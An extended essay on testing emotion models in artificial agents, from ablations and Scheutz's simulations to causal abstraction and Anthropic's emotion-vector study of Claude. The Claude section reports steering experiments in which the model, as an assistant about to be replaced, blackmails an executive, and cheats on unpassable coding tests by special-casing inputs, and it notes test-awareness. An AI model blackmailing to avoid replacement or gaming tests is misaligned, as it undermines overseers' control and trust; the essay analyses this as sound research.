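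A decay factor of 0.7 and a hiding threshold of 0.3 suit a fox that stays for four steps, but so does a timer that makes the agent hide for four steps after any signal of at least 0.3. A faint rustle of strength 0.5 distinguishes the two. The threat falls from 0.5 to 0.35 to 0.245, so the full agent hides for two steps, while the agent with the timer hides for four. Which is right depends on what the agent is supposed to model. If it is a vole, the modeller needs to know how long voles hide after a faint rustle, and she must not have used that fact to choose the settings.

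She can remove persistence gradually by lowering the 0.7. At 0.6 the agent hides for three steps after a clear sighting, at 0.5 for two, and at 0.2 for one. If it loses a few seeds for each exposed step, its performance declines in small stages. If a single exposed step is fatal, it survives at 0.67 and dies at 0.66, because 0.67³ is just above 0.3 and 0.66³ is just below. The same change inside the agent can look like a smooth decline on one measure and a break on another. Anyone claiming a difference in kind should check that the break isn't just a product of the chosen measure.

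Removing one part at a time can also hide a function. An agent that can both see and smell the fox may do equally well with only one of these senses but die without both. To find this out, the modeller would have to remove parts in pairs, and a model with twenty parts has 190 pairs. A smaller model has fewer pairs to test, and its behaviour is easier to explain. Cañamero admits that her Gridland agents were so complex that it was difficult to explain their behaviour by particular mechanisms or their interactions.

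### The same function by another mechanism

Suppose another agent carries no threat level from one step to the next. It keeps a list of sightings, with the time and strength of each. At every step it rereads the whole list, multiplies each strength by 0.7 for every step that has passed since, and hides if the largest result is at least 0.3. It will behave exactly like the full agent after any sequence of signals, because the full agent's rule, applied over and over, amounts to the same calculation:

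threat now = the largest of: signal now, 0.7 × signal one step ago, 0.49 × signal two steps ago, and so on

No test of behaviour can distinguish these two agents. The ablation showed that the agent needs something to keep it hidden once the fox is out of sight, but a fading level of threat is only one way to do that. Sloman points out that one example is enough to prove something possible, and the rereading agent proves that an agent can hide as the full agent does without a fading level of threat.

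The modeller can distinguish the two agents by changing their internal states. Suppose that one step after the sighting, when the threat is 0.7, she sets it to zero. The full agent comes out and stays out. The rereading agent comes out for one step, then recalculates the threat from its list as 0.49 and hides again. If she erases the list instead, the rereading agent comes out and stays out.

Behaviour can distinguish a lasting state from a record when the state mixes together things that the record keeps apart. Scheutz, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, describes a robot that has to decide whether to ask people for directions in a noisy place, where it often mishears them. Its mood consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for recent successes (P) and one for recent failures (N). Both fade slowly. The robot estimates

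value of asking = (1 + P² − N²) × chance of success × benefit − cost

and asks only if the value is above zero. With an invented chance of 0.5, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3, a robot in a neutral mood puts the value at 2. If each failure moves N 30 per cent of the way towards 1, and we ignore the fading, three failures in a row bring the value down to 1.55, then 0.70, then −0.16, and the robot gives up.

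Failures at other tasks also raise N, so a robot that had dropped three cups might not ask for directions. The dropped cups would not affect that decision in a robot that kept a separate record of how often people had answered. Scheutz treats this as a limitation, and regards mood as a substitute for better information when the robot has none. For a psychologist who wants to model human gloom, it may be the most useful feature, since a bad morning at work can also make people pessimistic about unrelated things. Replacing the mood with accurate records would improve the robot's decisions but make it a worse model of human gloom.

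### Agents with and without emotional control

In the early 2000s Scheutz and his colleagues ran many comparisons of this kind. *Affect and Agent Control* (Scheutz and Sloman, 2001) simulated a field of about 800 by 800 units in which food appeared at random. Agents died if they ran out of energy or touched one another or a lethal object, and some of the lethal objects moved. One type of agent always headed for food. The other had a state called "hunger", which made food attractive only when its energy was low. Agents that lived long enough had offspring. The table gives the average number of agents alive after 10,000 updates, over ten runs. Each run began with five agents of one type or, in the last two columns, five of each.

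| Lethal objects (still + moving) | Always drawn to food, alone | Hunger, alone | Always drawn to food, mixed | Hunger, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| 30 + 30 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Hunger's apparently enormous advantage here depended on the agents having offspring. When Scheutz and Sloman prevented reproduction, agents without hunger nearly always did slightly better. Their explanation is that agents with hunger stayed away from food when they weren't hungry and so spread out, which gave their offspring fewer competitors nearby at birth. Hunger therefore helped mainly by keeping agents out of crowds when they didn't need food. A good control would be an agent whose interest in food went on and off by a timer, regardless of its energy, since it might spread out just as well. The advantage also shrank when food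 was scarce, because an agent that waits until it is hungry may then find nothing.

Hunger is at best a borderline emotion. The anger in Scheutz's 2004 experiment comes closer to the ordinary idea. His agents needed food and water, and each collision with another agent could raise a number that made them more likely to fight:

rate of change of anger = anger × (gain × rate of collisions − discount)

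Anger grows while collisions are frequent and fades by a constant proportion when they stop, so it persists much as the threat level does. Scheutz compared angry agents with otherwise identical calm ones, varying how strongly water and other agents attracted them. He ran each combination forty times for 10,000 cycles and counted the survivors. The highest average came from angry agents at one particular combination. Scheutz concluded that anger was useful for survival, but his statistical test gave p < 0.09, which did not meet his own threshold of 0.05. Picking the best of many combinations also makes a lucky result more likely. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that anger is useful, even among simulated agents.

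The resources needed to run an emotion are harder to account for. Scheutz compares a chess program that searches through possible moves with one that chooses quickly using states such as frustration. The searching program will win more games, but if emotion is useful because it produces fairly good decisions with few resources, the number of wins is the wrong measure. He proposes dividing performance by cost, which includes the resources needed to keep the parts of the architecture in place, run their processes, and make changes such as starting or stopping a process.

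An agent that does almost nothing can score well on a ratio of performance to resources used. Suppose the searching program wins 60 games out of 100 using 1,000 units of resources, the emotional one wins 40 using 100, and a program that moves at random wins 1 using 1. The ratios are 0.06, 0.4 and 1, so the random program scores highest. It is safer to give every agent the same resources and compare what they achieve. Scheutz acknowledges that most of his group's results used only an overall measure of resource use.

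His group also found a case in which the control did better. In contests over food, the control agents kept a tally of their wins and losses and used it to decide who should get the next item. The other agents had fixed tendencies, such as avoiding their own kind and confronting everyone else. The control agents did better at every setting in the range that Scheutz reports. The fixed tendencies were more like temperaments than emotions, so the result is weak evidence about passing states such as fear. But it shows why a control should be a serious competitor and not merely an agent with something missing.

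Dörner and Starker's *Should successful agents have Emotions?* reports an ablation in the strict sense. Their program Psi, which implemented the theory behind Bach's MicroPsi, controlled a robot on a simulated island, where it had to find fuel and water, avoid damage and collect nuggets. The researchers ran twenty versions of Psi with different emotional settings, then ran the same twenty with arousal and resolution level fixed at a medium value. The versions with varying arousal and resolution level collected far more nuggets (t = 14.62) and broke down far less often (t = −7.96). Six of the eight measures differed clearly between the groups, but the number of failed attempts to move and the number of times the robot approached an object did not.

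These are large effects, and the original twenty also behaved much like twenty people who controlled the same robot, with a correlation of 0.88. It is less certain what the ablation removed. A robot with arousal fixed at a value other than medium might have coped better. Variation might also help by itself, by preventing the robot from getting stuck. One could check this by replaying the changes in arousal and resolution from one robot's run in another robot. The second robot would then have exactly as much variation, but unrelated to its own situation. If it collected as many nuggets, the link between situation and arousal would not explain the original robots' advantage.

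### Comparing a model with people

An emotion that helps an agent survive may be nothing like a human one. Researchers who built virtual people usually asked an audience how believable the characters were. In *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans*, Gratch and Marsella objected that nobody had agreed on what "believable" meant. In one health program, people found a cartoon highly believable although its designers had deliberately made it unrealistic in several ways.

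Gratch and Marsella compared EMA with people using the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, which clinicians use to compare a patient's way of coping with that of healthy adults. Respondents are given a story in stages and answer questions about their reactions at each one. In one story, you urgently need a document that proves your qualifications but can't find it. A few days later it is still missing, and in the end you have to prove your qualifications in another, less satisfactory way. They tested whether EMA's ratings, emotions and ways of coping changed from stage to stage as people's did. They report that EMA did quite well, and that the comparison showed where it needed more work.

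Comparing EMA's responses to stories with people's is a better test than asking whether a face looks sad, because it covers several internal variables and how they change. But someone has to translate each story into goals, probabilities and values before EMA can process it, and a helpful translation can supply part of the result that the model is supposed to produce. The human data are also only what people say about a story, and someone who expects to stay calm about losing a document may get upset when it happens.

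EMA's builders later partly addressed both problems by having people play the board game Battleship for money. The opponent worked for the experimenters, watched the player's board through a hidden camera, and decided who won. EMA predicts that people who are losing and can do little about it will come to care less about winning. Among the 101 players, those who were losing lowered their estimate of their chances from about 55 to 27 per cent and, on average, also valued winning less. Players who hadn't cared much about winning at the start showed the opposite pattern. EMA failed part of the test, because the results gave less support to its account of wishful thinking, which its builders concluded they would have to extend.

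A questionnaire provides much weaker evidence about a language model than about EMA. EMA had not been trained on questionnaires, so its rules partly explain why its answers changed as people's did. A language model has been trained on many accounts of people losing important documents, and quite possibly on the questionnaire itself and articles about how people answer it. If it answers like a healthy adult, the obvious explanation is that it has learned how healthy adults answer.

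Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a language model with a worry-like state would say it was worried about the document 95 per cent of the time, and a model trained on the same text without that state would say so 94 per cent of the time. Hearing "I'm worried" then raises the odds that the state exists by about 1 per cent (95/94). Asking a hundred similar questions adds little, because all the answers may come from the same training. A denial is equally uninformative, because developers can train a model to say it has no emotions.

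A model's report about its own state would be better evidence if it tracked something the model couldn't have learned from text. A researcher could change an internal state by steering, as Anthropic's researchers have done with emotion representations in Claude. Without mentioning the change to the model, the researcher could then check whether its description of its state changes to match. Steering may only change what the model writes about fear, so the researcher would also have to look for effects that involve no emotional language, such as a change in how long the model searches before settling for a solution.

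### Brain damage as a benchmark

Injury and disease sometimes remove a component from a person, which nobody can do just to test a theory. When a good model loses the corresponding part, it should fail in the same way those people do.

In Damasio's Iowa gambling task, a card game, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, kept choosing the decks with big wins and bigger losses. Wagar and Thagard modeled this damage in *Spiking Phineas Gage* (2004). They named the model GAGE, after a railway foreman who survived an iron rod shooting through his head in 1848. According to *Week 6* (2008), a reading group's summary of the paper, the injury turned a dependable, level-headed man into an impulsive and profane one.

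GAGE consists of artificial neurons that fire in pulses, with groups representing different brain areas. One group, for the nucleus accumbens, acts as a gate. It combines emotional signals from the amygdala with information about context from the hippocampus and predictions of future consequences from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. With all its areas working, the model learned to prefer the good decks. When Wagar and Thagard disabled the prefrontal group, the immediate appeal of the large wins passed through the gate unopposed, and the model chose the bad decks, as the patients did.

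Wagar and Thagard knew how the patients behaved when they designed the model, so this match doesn't show how the model behaves in a new situation. In the original task, the bad decks pay out several times before the first heavy loss, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. Fellows and Farah (2005) created a new situation by rearranging the cards so that the losses came early. Patients with the same kind of damage then chose about as well as healthy people. Their difficulty in the original task may therefore have been reversing what they had learned, rather than sensing that a deck was dangerous. A modeller could test the damaged version of GAGE on the rearranged decks. If it still chose badly, it would have reproduced the patients' original behaviour for the wrong reason.

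Like Maia and McClelland's questioning of players, a study by North and O'Carroll (2001) casts doubt on Damasio's view that doing well at the game depends on bodily signals. People with spinal cord damage did as well as people without it, although such damage spares the vagus nerve, which also carries signals from the body to the brain.

Two abilities can fail together because both depend on a third mechanism, even if neither depends on the other. Sloman argues that this may be true of Damasio's patients, who had trouble with both emotion and decisions. Many readers have concluded from these cases that good decisions require emotion, which Sloman calls an obvious mistake. Tests of artificial models can mislead in the same way. A programmer who deletes a module called "emotion" may also delete the memory that the planner was using, and the planner's failure would then not be evidence that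 planning requires emotion.

A patient known as S.M. lost both amygdalae, small structures on each side of the brain, to a rare genetic disease. She showed no fear of snakes, horror films or a haunted house. In *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage*, Feinstein and colleagues (2013) asked S.M. and two other patients with the same disease to take a breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, compared with three of twelve healthy volunteers. But before a later breath, when they knew what was coming, the patients showed weaker bodily signs of anticipation than the volunteers.

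A model with a single fear component, labelled "amygdala", would be wrong, because removing that component would leave it unable to panic at anything. A better model needs at least two routes to fear, one that handles dangers in the outside world and learns to anticipate them, and another that responds to trouble inside the body. The agent in the field could have both routes if shortness of breath also raised its threat level. A tester who disconnected the agent's eyes and then tested it only with foxes would wrongly conclude that she had removed its fear.

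The benchmark is based on only three people, their disease may have begun early enough for their brains to adapt, and some theorists might count panic at suffocation as a different emotion from fear of a snake. But it is demanding, because the same damage has to remove one reaction from a model and leave another, which is much harder than making the model generally worse.

### Causal abstraction

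In *Agents with or without Emotions?*, Scheutz (2002) complained that researchers often take a coarse description of an emotional process and program it more or less directly. For example, if people become sad after being disappointed, the program moves from a state called "disappointment" to a state called "sadness". The program reproduces this sequence but leaves out the detailed causes that could have led a person to a different state under different conditions. Causal abstraction is an exact way to check for this fault.

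It requires a detailed system, a simpler model of it, and a map that assigns each detailed state to a simple one. The map also has to say which change to the simple model corresponds to each change in the detailed system. One can then proceed in either order. One can change the detailed system, let it run and simplify the result, or one can simplify first, make the corresponding change and let the simple model run. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both orders always lead to the same place:

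simplify(intervene(system)) = intervene(simplify(system))

Beckers and Halpern (2019) developed a general theory of this kind in *Abstracting Causal Models*, and Geiger and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language-processing networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

The agent in the field is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose somebody proposes replacing its threat level with a countdown of the steps it still has to hide, including the present one:

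| Threat level | Countdown |
|---|---|
| 0.875 to 1 | 4 |
| 0.612 to 0.875 | 3 |
| 0.429 to 0.612 | 2 |
| 0.3 to 0.429 | 1 |
| below 0.3 | 0 |

The countdown falls by one at each step, unless a new signal sets it to a higher number. Suppose the agent has just seen the fox clearly, so its threat level is 1. The modeller changes the level to 0.5. One step later it is 0.35, which corresponds to a countdown of 1 in the table. If she simplifies first, she starts with a countdown of 4, changes it to 2, and also gets 1 after a step. Both orders give the same countdown for every threat level, because multiplying by 0.7 always moves the level down one row. The countdown omits the exact threat level but keeps everything that affects when the agent hides.

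Suppose we simplify the model further, to a single switch that is "alarmed" when the threat level is at least 0.3 and "calm" otherwise. Threat levels of 1 and 0.343 both count as alarmed. If no new signal arrives, an agent at 1 will still be hiding at the next step, but an agent at 0.343 will have come out. The switch can have only one rule for what follows "alarmed", so it will be wrong about one of them. The test therefore shows that this simplification has removed a function, which is keeping track of how much longer to hide.

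With the rereading agent, the test fails if the countdown stands for the number the agent has just calculated, because setting that number to zero has no effect on the next step. The test succeeds if the countdown stands for the whole list of sightings and changing it means rewriting the list. But the map then has to include discounting every sighting and finding the largest, which is most of what the agent does.

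A serious objection concerns how complicated the map may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can match any algorithm if there is no limit on the map's complexity. They also demonstrate this with language models that had random weights. These models had learned nothing and couldn't finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The researchers nevertheless found maps under which swapping parts of the models' internal activity between sentences always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. A match found with an unrestricted map is therefore not enough to show that a network implements the algorithm.

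Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which treat each variable as a direction, or a few directions, in the network's activity. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and a network might store a variable as a curve. Sutter and colleagues conclude that once researchers allow more complicated maps, they have no principled way to limit their complexity.

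The objection matters little for the countdown, because anyone can check the five rows of its map. It matters much more for a network with billions of weights, where a computer searches for the map and may find one that computes the variable itself instead of reading it from the network. A researcher who claims to have found a fear variable in such a network should decide before the search what kind of map to allow, then test the resulting map on situations that the search didn't use. She should also run the same search on an untrained network. If that search also finds a fear variable, the variable comes from the map rather than the network.

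## Emotion representations in language models as a test case

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published in April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic reported variables of this kind in the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to 171 emotion words, and changed its behaviour by shifting that activity along them. They say that Claude has functional emotions, meaning humanlike patterns of expression and behaviour that depend on these internal representations, but they don't claim that it feels anything.

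### From stories to vectors

Claude wrote the material itself. For each emotion it wrote twelve stories on each of a hundred topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice, which makes 205,200 stories in all. Its instructions banned the emotion word and direct synonyms, so a frightened character had to tremble or hide and could not simply be "afraid". The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activity from the fiftieth token onwards (a token is a word or a piece of one), by which point the emotion should be clear. For fear, they calculated

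fear vector = average activity over the fear stories − average over all the emotions

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, and averaged (5, 2) over the fear stories and (3, 2) over all the emotions. Subtracting the second average from the first would give a fear vector of (2, 0). A researcher would look for fear in a new passage by checking how high the first number was, and would steer the model towards fear by increasing it. Real models use thousands of numbers, and many of them vary for reasons unrelated to emotion. The team therefore recorded the model's activity on neutral dialogues and removed the main patterns in that activity from every vector.

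A vector made this way might still detect something else that was common in the stories. Several checks count against this. In a large collection of ordinary documents, each vector was most active in passages that fitted its emotion. The team also wrote twelve messages that implied an emotion without naming it. In one, which resembles the case of the woman in the dark house, somebody is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. The vectors for the implied emotions generally responded. When the researchers steered the model and asked what had just happened, it did not invent events from the stories.

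The most convincing check changed only the dose in a user's message. The user says that he feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector was more active in the model's later layers, although the message was just as cheerful. The vector therefore responds to the danger of the situation, not only to the tone of the message. In a related test with a range of doses, the "afraid" vector grew more active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels.

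The vectors also form a map like the ones described earlier. Its main axis runs from negative to positive emotions. For the 45 words that also appear in an older study of people, this axis correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence, and the next axis correlated at 0.66 with their ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this very surprising, because they expect a much simpler program would find similar structure in the stories, or even in the words alone. They treat the map as a check that the vectors make sense. Their main evidence that the vectors affect the model's behavior comes from steering.

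### Choosing between activities

The researchers listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had Claude choose between the two activities in every possible pair. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as chess federations do for players. An activity's score tended to be higher the more its description activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and lower the more it activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

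They then added an emotion vector while the model read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the average score of the steered activities by 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another would now win about 77 per cent with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors the team tried, a vector's correlation with the original scores predicted well how far steering with it would shift them (r = 0.85).

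The vectors clearly influence Claude's choices, but they may do so partly by changing what it thinks the options are. Steered with the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3 (as a fraction of the usual size of the model's activity), Claude described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter. Cheerfulness may also make a person see a dull job more favorably, but it doesn't make her mistake fraud for something pleasant.

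### Blackmail and cheating

In the best-known experiment, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the inbox that another system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Alex can use the affair to threaten Kyle. The researchers steered the model throughout the scenario at a strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Runs that ended in blackmail |
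|---|---|
| None | 22 per cent |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 per cent |
| Away from "calm" | 66 per cent |
| Towards "calm" | 0 per cent |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 per cent |

The last row is the best evidence that the "desperate" vector affects the model's behavior in ordinary runs, because the blackmail stopped when the researchers reduced the vector's activity. Steering towards the vector could show only what an artificially high level of activity does.

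The percentages are weak evidence of how often Claude would blackmail anyone in real use. The team had to test an earlier version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test and never blackmailed. Alex was also instructed to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, which invites thoughts of self-preservation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 22 per cent as the rate across a set of such scenarios, but the paper gives that rate for a single scenario.

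The second experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, a program had to add up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than the standard method. But the numbers in the test lists rose in equal steps, so a short formula could give their sum. Claude could cheat by writing a program that checked only ten entries and then applied the formula, which would give wrong answers for lists that broke the pattern elsewhere.

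Across all seven tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with the "desperate" vector suppressed (−0.1) to about 70 per cent with it amplified (+0.1). With the "calm" vector, the rate fell from about 65 to about 10 per cent over the same range. On the addition task, Claude cheated in 30 per cent of unsteered runs, in all runs with "desperate" at +0.05, and in none with it at −0.05.

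When the researchers steered Claude away from "calm", its text included capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they steered it toward "desperate", it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and showed no emotion. An imitation of desperation would consist of desperate-sounding text, but here the behaviour changed without any such text. The model may still have learned the link between desperation and cheating from stories in which desperate people cut corners quietly, so the result is better evidence of what the representation does than of where it came from.

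### Which directions the researchers compared

Steering strongly enough in any direction might disturb a model's behaviour, so the effects of other directions matter. In the blackmail scenario, steering towards "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail, so neither a negative state nor a disturbance is enough in general to cause it. Steering away from "nervous" raised the rate, and Claude then expressed few moral reservations. With steering towards "angry", the rate rose up to a strength of about 0.025 and fell beyond that. At 0.1, Claude sent a furious message about the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage over Kyle.

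The team also made "deflection vectors" from dialogues in which a speaker has one emotion and shows another, as when someone desperate for a promotion calmly praises the colleague who got it. The "anger deflection" vector was active on phrases such as "I am not angry", and also while Claude wrote a politely worded blackmail email. Steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect on the rate of blackmail, which is evidence against reading this activity as hidden anger. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that these vectors represent the act of not showing an emotion.

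These comparison directions all came from emotion words, so they don't show whether the effect comes from desperation or from something that usually accompanies it. For example, the "desperate" vector makes the words "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and urgency alone might lead a model to cut corners. A researcher could test this with a vector made from stories about people who are rushed but enjoying themselves, such as a cook on a busy night. If that vector also produced blackmail in 72 per cent of runs, the "desperate" vector would represent time pressure, and its name would be misleading. Steering with random vectors of the same strength would show how much effect any vector of that strength has.

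### Whose emotion it is

In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" vector became highly active well before Alex threatened anyone, when Claude read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. The vector was active again when Claude, as Alex, reasoned about its own position. Steering throughout the scenario may therefore have changed how the model represented both Kyle and Alex. At least part of the effect concerned Alex, because Claude wrote about its own imminent destruction in the steered runs. An experimenter could separate the two effects by steering only while the model reads the emails, or only while it writes.

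The team looked for representations that belonged specifically to the assistant and found none. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, almost at right angles to it, for the other speaker's emotion. Replacing the human and the assistant with two other characters made little difference. Steering towards "the other speaker is afraid" made Claude offer reassurance, while steering towards "the current speaker is afraid" made it write as if it were afraid.

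The woman in the dark house can also represent somebody else's fear, such as her son's, but only her own fear makes her heart race and takes over her attention. Nobody has found an emotion that plays such a role in Claude, so one could object that the vectors are "just" role-play. Sofroniew and colleagues answer that Claude does all its work by playing the assistant, so whatever influences the character influences what the system does. They are right about behaviour, since a threat that a character sends by email is still a threat, but their answer doesn't show that the system has emotions of its own in addition to those it represents in its characters.

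### How long it lasts

The vectors mostly track the emotion that is relevant to the next few words. If Claude writes a sad story for a cheerful user, the "sad" vector is active during the story and may subside when it ends. The team looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character had one of fifteen emotions. The classifier identified the emotion 76 per cent of the time when the character was hiding it and 39 per cent when the conversation was about a neutral topic, compared with 7 per cent by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. The researchers concluded that it may have learned peculiarities of their dialogues instead of a lasting emotional state.

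Earlier events still have an effect. In one test, a user says that things in the marriage have been either really good or really hard, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both cases. When things had been hard, the "happy" vector was less active during the description and much less active just before Claude replied. Language models do this through attention, which lets the network draw on earlier text whenever it processes a new token. This makes them more like the agent that rereads its list of sightings than the one with a fading threat level. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that a lasting state might exist in a form their methods could not detect.

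The steering experiments can't settle this, because the researchers kept adding the vector throughout each run. A more informative test would be to steer the model only while it reads one neutral paragraph, then give it an unrelated choice without steering. The text would be the same in steered and unsteered runs, so any difference in the choice would have to come from activity the model had stored while reading.

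### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't steer Claude in this way because Anthropic hasn't published its weights, but they can look for the same structure in models whose weights are public. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed Anthropic's published method as closely as possible with the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 showed the intended emotion.

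| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Hollowell counts the valence result as a replication but not the arousal result, although the two models' figures for arousal are almost identical. In Gemma, the arousal axis appeared only with the full list of 171 emotions and only in some layers. With random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43. According to Hollowell, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found best correlations of 0.17 to 0.21 with one collection of stories and 0.41 to 0.45 with another. How clearly arousal appears in these maps therefore depends a good deal on which words and stories the researcher chooses.

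Results from Gemma also support the Anthropic team's remark that such a map is unsurprising. A language model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, before considering any context. The map Hollowell made from Gemma's lists alone had a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings, but only 0.18 with arousal ratings.

One of Hollowell's tests failed. Hollowell gave Gemma the twelve messages that imply an emotion, and the matching vector was never the most active of the 171. After Hollowell corrected for some vectors always being more active than others, the matching vector was among the top fifteen every time. Hollowell doesn't count this as a success, because the correction came after the failure. The test also measured activity at the end of the user's message, where Anthropic's team had found a weaker signal than just before the reply.

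Hollowell did not steer Gemma. Xing and colleagues steered other open models, but they mainly measured which emotion the model named in a picture. So neither study tests whether an emotion vector can make a model cheat or blackmail someone, and we still depend on Anthropic's own experiments for those results.

Later training also affects which emotions a model represents. Anthropic's team found broadly similar patterns of activity in Claude before and after its training as an assistant. But after the training, the representations of "brooding" and "gloomy" were more active when Claude was about to reply, and those of "playful" and "enthusiastic" were less active. Hollowell mentions that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found a different result in Gemma, whose training as an assistant increased its tendency to express distress. So even if models learn similar emotion concepts from text, later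 training can lead them to use those concepts quite differently.

### The objection from human emotion

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that Claude represents emotion concepts but doesn't have functional emotions. They ask whether its states interpret a situation in context and reorganise attention, decisions and motivation in response, as emotions do in people, not whether it has a body or feelings. They find partial evidence of interpretation. They call the evidence of reorganisation mixed, but they also say outright that Claude's representations do not reorganise its processing.

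Their doubt about interpretation comes from brain research. They cite a meta-analysis by Lindquist and colleagues (2012), which found no emotion that consistently activated a brain region of its own. They say more recent work shows that the same emotion produces different patterns in different people and on different occasions. A single, consistent "afraid" vector therefore looks to them more like the meaning of a word than like fear.

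But a consistent pattern need not be confined to one brain region. In *Discrete Neural Signatures of Basic Emotions*, Saarimäki and colleagues (2016) scanned people's brains while short films or their own imagination evoked six emotions. A program trained to recognise the emotions from brain activity during one task could also recognise them during the other, and in people whose scans it had not been trained on. Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett (2017) reply that the pattern such a program learns is a statistical summary, which need not occur in any single episode of fear, just as the average household may have 2.4 members although no actual household does.

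That reply is reasonable, but it applies to Claude too. Each of its vectors is an average over 1,200 stories, and the activity for individual stories could vary widely around it. Goldenberg and Gross compare an average in the machine with single episodes in people. Finding out whether Claude's representation of fear is more uniform than human fear would require measuring how much individual cases vary in both.

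They also say that emotion should depend on how a situation is appraised, so that one event can frighten one person and excite another. Claude meets this requirement to some extent. It responded differently to the same party depending on how the marriage was going, and to the same cheerful message depending on the dose. These appraisals mostly concern somebody else's situation. The programming tasks come closer to appraisal in EMA's sense, because the "desperate" vector became more active as Claude's attempts failed and less active once its program passed the tests.

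### Whether a fixed network can narrow its attention

The second part of the objection is about architecture. Goldenberg and Gross point out that every pass through the network has the same structure, and they say that there is no narrowing of attention and no speeding up of decisions. The premise is correct, since the model uses the same layers and the same weights for every token. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the weights don't determine by themselves how the network distributes its attention. For each new token, the network gives every earlier token a score for relevance, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

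share of one token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

Suppose, to simplify, that there are only three earlier items, one about the company's results, one about a staff lunch and one about Alex's replacement, with scores of 1, 1 and 2. The item about the replacement gets about 58 per cent of the attention and the others get 21 per cent each. The scores depend on the model's current activity, so steering can change them. If steering raises the last score to 4, the item about the replacement gets about 91 per cent and the others get less than 5 per cent each. Attention has narrowed without any change to the weights, much as fear can narrow a person's attention within a second without rewiring the brain.

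Experiments could test whether this happens in Claude. A large model calculates many such sets of shares for every token, and a change in one of them might mean nothing. "Attention" also may not mean the same thing in a network as in a person. A better experiment would therefore measure behavior as well. A researcher could put a routine request among the emails, steer the model towards "desperate", and count how often it overlooks the request. If it overlooked the request more often than it does without steering, while its attention shifted to the threat, that would be good evidence of narrowing.

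Speed can also be measured in a model that reasons in writing, by counting the tokens it writes before it decides, since each token takes the same amount of computation. In the transcripts Anthropic's team published for the addition task, the unsteered model tried several honest alternatives and then wrote that the limit was probably too strict, while the model steered towards "desperate" looked for a shortcut in the test inputs. This is only one pair of transcripts, and someone would have to count tokens over many runs to know whether desperation shortens the search.

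Goldenberg and Gross have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the architecture. They say that emotion representations influence what Claude writes in the same way as any other feature of the context. Mentioning Paris in a prompt also shifts the model's attention and changes its answer, and nobody would call that an emotion. So evidence of emotion has to show that the changes caused by an emotion vector spread further through the system, or fit together better, than those caused by an equally strong vector for something unemotional.

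Zare reaches a similar conclusion using a standard that Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) proposed for deciding whether a language model has beliefs. It requires a representation to play its characteristic role in producing the output. Steering shows that Claude's emotion vectors influence the output, but not that they change appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act together, as an emotion would. The standard also requires that a representation survive rephrasing and that one way of reading it work for every topic, and Zare considers neither established for emotion. Its accuracy condition hardly applies, because fear can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true or false.

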